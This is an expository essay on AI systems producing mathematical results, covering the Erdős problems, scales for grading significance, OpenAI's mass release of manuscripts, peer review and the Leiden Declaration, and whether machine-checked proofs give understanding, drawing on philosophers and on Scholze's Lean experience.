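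A later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), covers many more AI contributions to the Erdős problems. About 60 of those made with little human involvement had no known comparable literature. For about 25 others, people found comparable literature afterwards, so roughly three in ten of the contributions that at first appeared to have no precedent turned out to have one.

Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published work in this way. They think AI systems do it so often on these problems because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when a person found them. People may have found the "new" solutions too, and not thought them worth publishing. If this explanation is right, the three-in-ten figure doesn't carry over to famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would have noticed a published proof.

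### What makes a new theorem significant

Most new statements, such as arbitrary sums, do not matter. The number theorist G. H. Hardy offered a less obvious example in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Apart from trivial cases, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals:

8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089

Hardy thought this suitable for a puzzle column, but saw nothing in it to interest a mathematician. He called a theorem "serious" if it connects significant mathematical ideas, and he named two marks of such ideas:

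- **Generality.** The idea is part of many mathematical constructions and helps to prove theorems of different kinds. Primes pass this test, but reversing a number's digits does not, because the result depends on writing numbers in base ten.
- **Depth.** Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with harder ideas usually lower down. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs only whole numbers. To find out how densely the primes occur, mathematicians had to go down to the theory of functions.

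This account explains why the infinitude of primes is a serious theorem even though its proof is short, but someone still has to decide which ideas are significant. Hardy himself could misjudge where an idea would lead. He took comfort in believing that number theory had no warlike use, but it later became a basis of modern cryptography.

Tao doubted that any single quality could define good mathematics. In his essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007), he lists about twenty things the phrase can mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying existing results, explaining something clearly, and being elegant, deep or useful. A result can have one of these qualities without another, as when a proof settles an important question by an inelegant method.

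His main example is Szemerédi's theorem. If a set contains a positive proportion of the whole numbers, it contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this in 1936, and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975 with a long, intricate argument. Hillel Furstenberg soon gave a proof using ideas from the study of systems that evolve over time, and Gowers later gave one using a new form of Fourier analysis. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

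When Szemerédi's theorem was proved in 1975, a referee could recognize that it solved a hard problem, but its links to other fields took decades to emerge. Klowden and Tao conclude from Tao's essay that good mathematics tends to become part of a larger story, whichever virtue it starts with. One such story is the contrast between structure and randomness, which recurs in the proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. Whether a result has become part of a larger story is a useful test after thirty years, but a journal editor has to decide sooner.

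### Grading an AI result

A list of twenty virtues is also too long for a news report about AI. Feng and colleagues worried that outsiders could not tell a major advance from a triviality, even when they knew that the proof was correct. They therefore proposed a scale of mathematical significance with five levels:

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students |
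| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable peer-reviewed research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Worthy of the five leading general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important and influential for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

A separate letter records who did the work: H for mainly human, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous AI. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar scale for its collection of open problems, from "moderately interesting" through "solid result" and "major advance" to "breakthrough".

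Two AI results illustrate the levels. Problem 1051 concerns sums of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …, where the a's are increasing whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the total must be irrational if the a's grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must. The team found no earlier solution, but the proof seems to use a classical idea. They judged the problem to be of only mild wider interest and rated the result A1. Mathematicians then worked with AI systems to extend it to a broader family of sums, and the team rated the resulting paper C2.

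The second result, from OpenAI's October release, is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a much weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had been able to prove for more than a century. It states that the zeta function's nontrivial zeros all lie to the left of some vertical line with real part below 1. OpenAI's model proved this for the line at 7/8. This implies that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows roughly no faster than x^(7/8), whereas earlier theorems gave no exponent below 1. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

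This result would have been at least a level 3, and arguably a level 4, on the day of its release. Forty-five days later, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which lowers the exponent to about 1/2. His proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, the wider family included in OpenAI's theorem, so the October theorem now follows from a stronger one. Its lasting importance depends on whether its method proves useful elsewhere. A grade that includes influence should therefore state when it was given.

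The scale has other limits. Level 2 contains most of the papers that mathematicians publish, from very minor to extremely influential. Feng and colleagues made this level so wide to avoid arguments about how to rank human work. Levels 2 and 3 also depend on what journals would accept. The quasi-Riemann result appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, so grading it requires guessing whether a leading journal would have accepted it. The scale is most useful for preventing large mistakes, such as reporting a level 0 result as a breakthrough.

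### Who sorted the 722 manuscripts?

When proofs took great effort, mathematicians mostly proved things their colleagues already found interesting. Klowden and Tao point out that this worked as a filter even though few people asked what "interesting" meant. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more results than that filter had ever let through at once.

The 722 manuscripts concern 372 problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it released manuscripts on about one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples.

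OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fourteen other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

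OpenAI grouped the papers by problem and subject, and other people tried to pick out the important ones. They used three methods:

- **Fame and age.** The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published a list of 30 results the day after the release, in 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). Its journalists went through each field and chose the best-known and oldest problems.
- **An AI ranking.** Leech and colleagues compared the release with a list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics that AI systems had ranked. They found apparent proofs for 90 of them. They also judged at least three results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.
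- **Expert reaction.** The website Proofs and Prompts collected more than 100 signed comments from mathematicians within days, and presented them as a record of the community's "gut feeling".

The first two methods are fast, but they rank problems rather than solutions, so they can miss a new method in the answer to an obscure question. Judging by fame also favours questions that are easy to state, and the AI ranking also relies on machines for the judgment in question.

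Experts can look at the solution itself. Roman Sauer wrote on Proofs and Prompts about a technique he has often used, which replaces a curved space with an object from the study of long-run averages. He found this technique, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems could hardly be further apart. This is evidence of generality in Hardy's sense, which the problems' fame or ranking would not have revealed. But Sauer could see it because the technique was his own, and few people are in that position for most of the papers.

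The experts also reached different verdicts because they were judging different things. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Kontorovich said that a human who did this would immediately win a Fields Medal. Calegari saw barely any progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, but he was measuring the release against the needs of one field, so both judgments can be right.

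### What remains for peer review

Mathematicians normally leave such verdicts to peer review, in which a journal editor asks one or more experts to assess a paper. Fukui separates five jobs that editors give these referees. A proof checker does the first completely and the second in part:

| Job | What the referee asks | Can a proof checker do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the argument have gaps? | Yes, once the proof is in formal code |
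| Fidelity | Does the paper prove what it claims? | Partly, because people must confirm the formal statement |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | No |
| Understanding | Can other mathematicians read and use it? | No |
| Credit | Who should benefit from the publication? | No |

Fukui treats novelty as part of significance, but the Erdős cases suggest assessing the two separately. Whether a result is new is a factual question that an outsider with a good search tool can sometimes answer, while significance requires a judgment about the field.

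Referees were never fully reliable on correctness. Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Fukui also cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said that they first judge a paper's importance from quick opinions, and that the proof is checked later. Refereeing does sometimes work very well. In 1993 Nick Katz, refereeing Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked questions that exposed a serious gap. A proof checker would now reject a proof with such a gap, so referees could spend less time checking proofs and more on their other jobs, such as judging whether a result is new and significant.

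Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and suggested that Fukui formalize the argument in Lean. When he did, he found a step that he had never proved. The reviewer had used plausibility to decide whether the paper deserved an expert's time, and formalizing the proof in Lean was a fairer test. But people still choose whose files to check and study. Fukui leaves open whether dozens of volunteers would have tested a proof of the Riemann hypothesis overnight if it had come from someone unknown.

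Refereeing the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI did not withdraw would still take 1,438 reports, at two per manuscript. Feng and colleagues note that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and that only a handful of people may be able to assess a given result.

The best-known proposal for managing this is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference in the Dutch city of Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and philosophers published it on 2 June 2026. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, reports that more than 2,100 people signed it in nine days. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its main recommendations on attribution and review are that:

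- authors disclose the AI systems and other tools they used;
- only humans count as authors, and they take full responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work;
- authors make an active effort to trace the sources of a result, and state in the paper when they cannot;
- authors help reviewers by giving precise references, and formal proofs where feasible;
- professional organizations consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments that AI produced;
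- results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role.

OpenAI follows some of this. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the October release, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for revising and citing the papers. But it published the papers on GitHub rather than in journals, and Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. OpenAI also disagrees about authorship, arguing in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that listing humans as authors on AI-generated proofs would misrepresent how the proofs came about.

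The case for using peer-reviewed venues to check correctness is weaker now than when the working group wrote the Declaration, since mathematicians certified the Riemann hypothesis in a day without a journal. The case for using them to judge novelty and attribution remains strong, because somebody who knows the field has to notice that a lemma is a known theorem in different notation, or that the main idea belongs to a colleague.

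Even a conscientious author may be unable to trace the source of an AI system's idea. When Aletheia rediscovered published solutions, Feng and colleagues read its reasoning logs to check that it had not copied them during the run. The logs could not show whether it had learned them in training. The team calls this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and notes that formal verification cannot detect it.

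## Can a machine-checked proof give mathematical understanding?

The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One proof is by induction, and it begins with a formula, n(n + 1)/2, for the sum of the first n numbers. The formula gives 1 when n is 1, as it should. If it is right for some n, adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. The formula therefore holds for 1, so for 2, so for 3, and eventually for 100, where it gives 100 × 101/2 = 5,050.

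Another proof writes the sum forwards and then, underneath, backwards:

```
  1 +  2 +  3 + … + 100
100 + 99 + 98 + … +   1
```

Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row makes half of that.

Lean accepts both the induction proof and the pairing proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, but readers commonly say that only the pairing proof shows why. Pairing also produces the formula for the sum, but someone has to guess the formula before proving it by induction. Park (2026) writes in *The Wandering Must Continue* that adding up the hundred numbers verifies the total, but understanding begins only with the symmetry that pairing reveals.

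The kernel only confirms that each proof term has the right type, so this difference does not affect its check. Mathlib's proof of the general formula reverses the sum, as the pairing proof does. Its full formal version still relies on induction, because Lean builds up a long sum one term at a time, and proving that the order of the terms doesn't matter requires induction.

### What makes a proof explanatory?

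Aristotle distinguished demonstrations that establish a fact from those that also give the reason for it. The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Mark Steiner in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). Steiner held that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes its subject from related ones, so that varying the property yields related theorems.

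In the pairing proof, the property is that the numbers go up in equal steps. If we replace them with 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 399, each of the 100 columns adds up to 402, and the sum is half of 100 × 402, or 20,100. If we replace them with the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 10,000, the columns no longer have the same total, since 1 + 10,000 is 10,001 but 4 + 9,801 is 9,805. Anyone who follows the proof can see that the result depends on the equal steps.

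Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that whether a proof explains its theorem depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu then found an explanation in real analysis that mathematicians accept but that does not fit Steiner's theory. D'Alessandro says in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* (2020) that the theory is no longer popular, and he also criticizes the assumption that only proofs explain. Dedekind's ideals are an example in D'Alessandro's favor. They explain why 6 has two factorizations among the numbers a + b√−5, and most of the explanation is in the definition of an ideal.

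Philip Kitcher looked for explanation in a whole body of knowledge rather than in single proofs. On his account, we understand more when we can derive many facts from a few strict patterns of argument. The pairing pattern does well by this standard because it also gives the area of a triangle. Two copies of the triangle, one of them upside down, make a parallelogram. But induction applies far more widely, and few people find it more illuminating for that reason.

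Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's account on real closed fields, number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. One method proves a theorem for the real numbers and then transfers it to all the other systems by a general principle. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his 1979 book. He wrote that for the other systems such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof in the field and found that Kitcher's account contradicted the judgments of mathematicians.

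Marc Lange doubts that explanatory proofs all have one thing in common. He argues that in some cases the result has a striking symmetry, and a proof explains it by tracing it to a symmetry in the problem. For example, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1. When a polynomial equation has real coefficients, its non-real solutions always come in pairs like this. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but Lange thinks it is true because the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same if we swap i and −i throughout. Otávio Bueno and a co-author reply that it is unclear why this feature counts as a symmetry.

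Lange has also argued that proofs by induction do not explain the results they prove. We could start the induction above at 5 instead of 1, then work upwards by adding terms and downwards by subtracting them. He reasoned that if ordinary induction explains a result, so does this version. But then the cases n = 1 and n = 5 would help to explain each other, which is circular. Alan Baker denies that the two versions are equally explanatory, and other philosophers defend induction outright, so the common verdict on the two proofs of 5,050 is open to dispute.

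### Understanding as ability

Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos instead call a proof explanatory if it tends to produce understanding in its readers. Such a proof is likely to draw attention to the important step, organize the material into a coherent pattern and avoid overloading working memory. The pairing proof fits this description well, since a reader only has to remember that every column adds up to 101.

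Jeremy Avigad's 2008 chapter *Understanding Proofs* analyses understanding as a collection of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can, for example, fill in a missing step, pick out the main idea, say where an assumption matters and adapt the argument to a new case. On this account, people can test understanding, and there can be more than one kind. In *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (2023), Avigad discusses four developments in discrete geometry that depend on computation. He contrasts the computational understanding they provide with the conceptual understanding that mathematicians usually want.

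But a person can have the abilities without the grasp that should underlie them. A student may memorize the rule "add the first and last terms, multiply by the number of terms and halve the result" and use it to add up 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 399 without ever thinking about why it works. A question about summing squares would expose the gap, but the student could memorize a rule for that too.

Klowden and Tao raised a similar problem about AI in March 2026. They thought the ability to explain and defend a proof still worked as a marker of understanding, but asked whether people would have to redefine understanding if AI systems also passed that test. A defender of the ability account can answer that a system with all the relevant abilities does understand, though this leaves open whether any current system has them.

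### Thurston and the four-color theorem

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough for any map on a flat surface if neighbouring regions must have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which they checked by computer. The proof was controversial, but Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that this had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He compared them to people who print out the first 10,000 primes when they start using computers, and then find they didn't really want the list.

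Later work supports his reading. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalized a proof of the theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. This removed the remaining grounds for doubting the calculation, but the long list of cases still did not explain why the theorem is true.

Thurston also described what a formal version can lose. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object and the view of a graph through an ever stronger microscope. People learn these separately and spend years reconciling them. He thought the differences between these mental pictures start to disappear once people translate them into precise definitions.

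His most vivid example comes from his own career. As a young mathematician he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published them in a style that few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and graduate students had stopped entering it, although many approachable questions remained.

When Thurston worked on three-dimensional spaces, after his work on foliations, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought. He mailed them to about 1,200 people, and mathematicians ran seminars on them. The comparison with foliations is imperfect, because Thurston also blamed the credit system for driving people out of that field. Mathematicians who needed credit for their own theorems had little reason to stay in a field he seemed to be completing.

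Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had described the understanding a teacher might want to instil in students, and had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published research.

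One of Thurston's own examples shows that a good grasp of a proof's ideas is no substitute for checking it. He wrote in 1993 that experts had quickly come to believe Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. But the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in the proof, and Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help to repair it. Thurston never claimed that understanding could replace checking, and he called formalization a "very worthwhile project" that would help to simplify and clarify mathematics.

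### Rav's oracle

Yehuda Rav took the argument further in 1999 with a thought experiment that Weatherall and Wolfson describe. In it, an oracle can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be the end of mathematics, though it would be a utopia for someone who thinks that mathematics consists of establishing truths. He argued that mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs, and the oracle would remove the reason to search.

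The oracle would probably do less damage than Rav feared. A mathematician could find a proof sooner by using it to test each step of a tentative strategy. People who want to know why a statement is true would still have a reason to look for a proof. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he would be interested if an AI system settled a question about his field that had bothered him for years, but he would not consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true.

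Idrissi also argues that proofs matter for more than the understanding they give, because knowing that a statement is true is valuable in itself, sometimes enormously so. A long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual one can achieve different things, and he doubts that any single ranking of proofs from good to bad could account for these differences.

### Is correctness what makes a proof valuable?

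On what philosophers call the standard view of proof, a correct informal proof indicates a formal proof that somebody could write out with enough work. Avigad defends this view as an account of what justifies a theorem. Jody Azzouni adds that mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct because those proofs successfully indicate formal ones.

Weatherall and Wolfson object that the value of proofs lies elsewhere. They use "epistemic value" to mean how well a proof serves its purposes in mathematical practice, which include more than justifying a belief. They argue that formal correctness is not sufficient for this value. A correct proof may concern something no mathematician has reason to care about, or it may establish an interesting theorem in a way no human can follow.

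They also argue that formal correctness is not necessary, and their best evidence is a series of fruitful errors. Around 1900 Henri Poincaré asserted that a calculation that in effect counts the holes in a space was enough to recognize the three-dimensional sphere. He then found a counterexample, which can be built by gluing together the opposite faces of a dodecahedron. This led him to ask whether a stricter test would work, namely that every loop in the space can shrink to a point.

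The claim that it does became the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. By Weatherall and Wolfson's count, results that grew out of this mistake earned four Fields Medals and a million-dollar Millennium Prize, though Perelman declined his medal and the prize.

Gottlob Frege's error was more painful for him. He was about to publish the last volume of a work that derived arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in its axioms. They allowed a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and such a set contains itself if and only if it does not. Attempts to resolve the contradiction produced modern set theory and Russell's theory of types, a distant ancestor of Lean's logic.

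One can object that nobody values these arguments as proofs. Mathematicians learned from them by finding their errors, which they could do only because they held the arguments to a standard of correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson accept much of this. They grant that an incorrect argument justifies nothing by itself, and they do not expect anyone to find an accepted proof that cannot be formalized in any system. They argue that the value belongs to the whole process of proposing, testing and repairing arguments. The examples therefore show that an argument can contribute to mathematics without being correct, which is a weaker claim than that a proof need not be correct.

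All these examples are consistent with the standard view, on which a proof can have virtues besides correctness. Avigad argues that the qualities mathematicians look for in a written proof, such as a clear structure, may also help them recognize that a formal version exists. Klowden and Tao observe that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that somebody can probably repair the argument if it has a clear strategy.

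Another objection is that an informal proof usually has many formal versions, so it is unclear which one it indicates. The pairing proof, for example, could become a proof about lists or one about functions on a finite set. Avigad sees this variety as a strength, because it helps explain how readers can be confident that a formal version exists even though they haven't written one.

*Accepted proofs* (2023) also suggests that, on Avigad's view, a result by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze became a theorem only when Lean accepted it. But the standard view requires only that a formal proof exists, which can be true before anyone writes the proof down.

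The remaining dispute is about which kind of correctness depends on the other. Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, like an engineer's model of a bridge. On their account, ordinary proofs can be formalized because logicians designed their systems to fit them. They also hold that formal proofs are not why mathematicians believe theorems, and that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing a difficult argument. That was a fair description of mathematics until recently, but the events of 2026 count against it.

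### Proofs that people accepted before they could follow them

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result with both a written proof and Lean code. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible", but report that the formal version leaves little doubt about the result. The case also supports Weatherall and Wolfson's claim that correctness is not sufficient. As Park points out, people can have every reason to trust a formal proof and still lack an illuminating account of how the singularity forms.

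*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that when a written proof accompanies Lean code, readers may take Lean's acceptance of the code as support for the written argument, even though the two can differ. If the written argument is wrong, people who study it will misunderstand the subject, which is worse than not understanding it. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release differ from the formal ones, some significantly.

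Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the code could contribute little by confirming it. Buzzard praised the achievement but continued with his own formalization of a more modern proof. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he said Claude had taken a somewhat different route through the literature, which left his team with work to do. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, think Claude's 13 million lines probably have little ongoing value. They judge this code, like the discarded sphere-packing code, by what people can do with it.

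The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even longer. Alpöge estimated that a version for human readers would run past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four tests to the proof, but none of them checked whether anyone could follow the argument.

Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read the 17 million lines of Lean. She considers the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news, since calculations had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases and hardly anyone thought it false. She is excited that the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, although nobody knows where they are. She calls this the extraction problem.

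Torres reports two expert reactions that suggest it will be hard to extract the ideas from the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Other people have since made the proof far shorter, but that does not necessarily make it clearer.

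Klowden and Tao had already described what such proofs lack. Mathematicians form an impression of an argument, which the two call its "smell", before they check the individual steps. This impression depends partly on whether the argument seems to give insight, for instance by making clear which steps are hard and which are routine. A good paper also surrounds its deductions with a "penumbra" of heuristics, evidence and motivation, which helps readers judge whether the method would work elsewhere.

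They warned that an AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. They mentioned the solutions that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, found to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean verified these solutions, although they contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

Avigad and colleagues praise two AI proofs for adding to mathematical understanding. One is OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in discrete geometry, and the other is Anthropic's work on the density of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Other mathematicians have built on both.

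People can also write the explanation after a machine has produced the proof. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), the system AxiomProver received only the statements of three theorems and returned proofs in Lean. The human authors then wrote the paper without AI. They warn that the machine's proofs may not, at first glance, resemble the paper's account, because Lean is code for a type-checker and is hard to make readable.

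### What Scholze learned from a formalization

The best evidence that formalization can produce understanding comes from a project done largely by hand. Scholze and Clausen had proved a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, part of their effort to make algebra work better for objects that also have a notion of continuity. Scholze was not entirely sure of the proof, and in December 2020 he published *Liquid tensor experiment*, a challenge to formalize it.

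The mathematician Johan Commelin, who wanted to check Peter Scholze's proof in Lean, asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021), Commelin feared that after two years he would announce that the proof was fine and hear that everyone already knew, because Scholze had proved it.

Scholze reported on the project in June 2021, in a post on Xena called *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*. By then the team had formalized the part of the argument that worried him most, and found it correct apart from small imprecisions. He also said he had learned what made the proof work. When he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated number system.

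To prove a well-known lemma, the team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents. This made Scholze realize that the key step turned a non-convex problem about the real numbers into a convex problem about the whole numbers.

Lean also reduced the load on memory. Scholze could not keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and he suspected that readers had the same trouble. Lean always displays the current goal, and Commelin told Scholze that this let him work through the central argument while seeing only one or two steps ahead. Scholze concluded that the proof assistant had helped people to understand the proof. This fits Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's view that a proof explains better when it demands less of working memory.

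Scholze's report is the testimony of one exceptional mathematician about a proof he had helped to create, but it is strong evidence because he could say exactly what he had not understood before and what he understood afterwards. His understanding came from the work of formalizing, not from the kernel accepting the finished proof. He gave his report more than a year before the team completed the main theorem on 14 July 2022 (Commelin 2022). When an AI system formalizes a theorem in 11 days, nobody has to do that work.

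Even in this project, not every contributor needed to understand the proof. According to slides from a 2022 talk at the Topos Institute, people could choose subprojects that suited them without knowing the big picture, because Lean made sure that everything fitted together. Proof assistants can therefore help some people understand an argument while letting others contribute without understanding it.

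A finished library might help readers too. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes "proof at multiple resolutions", in which readers would see an outline suited to their expertise and open the formal details when they want them. The paper also says that current formal languages often obscure the main ideas, so the benefit depends on better tools.

### How to test for understanding

If understanding consists at least partly of abilities, we can test it by asking people to use them. Someone who understands the pairing proof can predict that it works for 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 399 but fails for the squares, and can explain why.

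A similar test exists for the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros where the zeta function would have none if the hypothesis is true. One of these functions, now named after them, even has a symmetry like that of the zeta function, but it has no formula as a product over the primes. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore break down when applied to the Davenport–Heilbronn function. A person who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to say where it breaks down and what the primes contribute at that point.

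Another test of understanding is whether someone can explain the proof to others. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain the proof of a significant new theorem to another in minutes. Mathematicians could also ask whether someone who has studied a proof can use its method on a different problem, or find a mistake that a colleague has planted in it.

The kernel tests none of this. It checks only the proof file, so its result is the same whether thousands of people understand the proof or nobody does. It accepts both the pairing proof and a proof that adds up the hundred numbers one by one. People can also understand a proof that no kernel has checked, as generations of students did when they learned the pairing proof from a teacher.

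A formal proof can make some of these tests easier. If we delete an assumption from a theorem, Lean marks the steps that no longer work, so a number theorist could use the Riemann files to look for places where the argument depends on the primes. Somebody still has to choose which assumption to delete and understand why those steps fail. Park proposes that mathematical institutes pay people to do this kind of work on major machine-produced proofs. Holders of these "comprehension residencies" would reconstruct and simplify a proof, and would have to deliver an explanation instead of a publication.

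## How far do mathematicians agree in these judgments?

Experiments only partly support the common view that mathematicians agree about proofs but disagree about beauty and importance. Mathematicians have split over whether a short calculus argument is a proof, and groups in Britain and China have ranked equations by beauty in much the same order. But mathematicians have a method for settling disputes about validity, and no comparable one for beauty or significance.

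### Does this argument count as a proof?

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). Hanna and Larvor report in *As Thurston Says?* that 29 called it valid and 80 called it invalid, for three different reasons.

The argument makes substitutions and takes limits, and arguments of this kind can easily have a gap where they take a limit. For example, the area under the curve x^k between x = 1 and x = 2 is (2^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) for every k except −1, where the formula would divide by zero. For k = −0.99 the area is about 0.6956, and as k approaches −1 it approaches ln 2, which is about 0.6931. The area under 1/x is in fact ln 2, but to conclude this from the limit, one must prove that the areas approach the area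 under the limiting curve. That is not true for every family of curves. A spike can get taller and narrower so that its area stays 1 while the height of the curve at each fixed point tends to 0. For x^k, the proof takes a few more lines. If an argument omits them, a strict reader can reject it, and a lenient reader can accept it because any expert could supply them.

Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument in the experiment. Participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, but most who accepted it still did after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

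Hanna and Larvor are more cautious. Some participants may have read quickly, and people tend to be generous to an argument whose conclusion they already believe. Others may have meant that they could turn the argument into a valid proof. In that case the disagreement was about how much a written proof may leave out. This reading fits the finding of Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say when asked what "proof" means.

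The calculus argument also seems to be an unusual case. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the arguments using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

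Mathematicians disagree about whether a picture can justify even a single step of a proof. The graph of x − sin x appears to cross zero at x = 0 and to rise everywhere. Both observations depend on an accurate drawing, since a slightly different function would look the same. But once we know that the curve always rises, even a rough sketch shows that it crosses zero only once. In an experiment by Weber and Mejía-Ramos that Hanna and Larvor describe, very few mathematics professors accepted steps that depend on an accurate drawing, while slightly more than half accepted steps that need only a rough sketch. The professors were judging what is acceptable in an undergraduate class, so they might be stricter about a journal article.

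Context affects verdicts on whole proofs too. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments attributed to either colleagues or students, and their verdicts on the same argument changed with the supposed author. This is somewhat reasonable, because a teacher wants a student to show steps that a colleague can take for granted.

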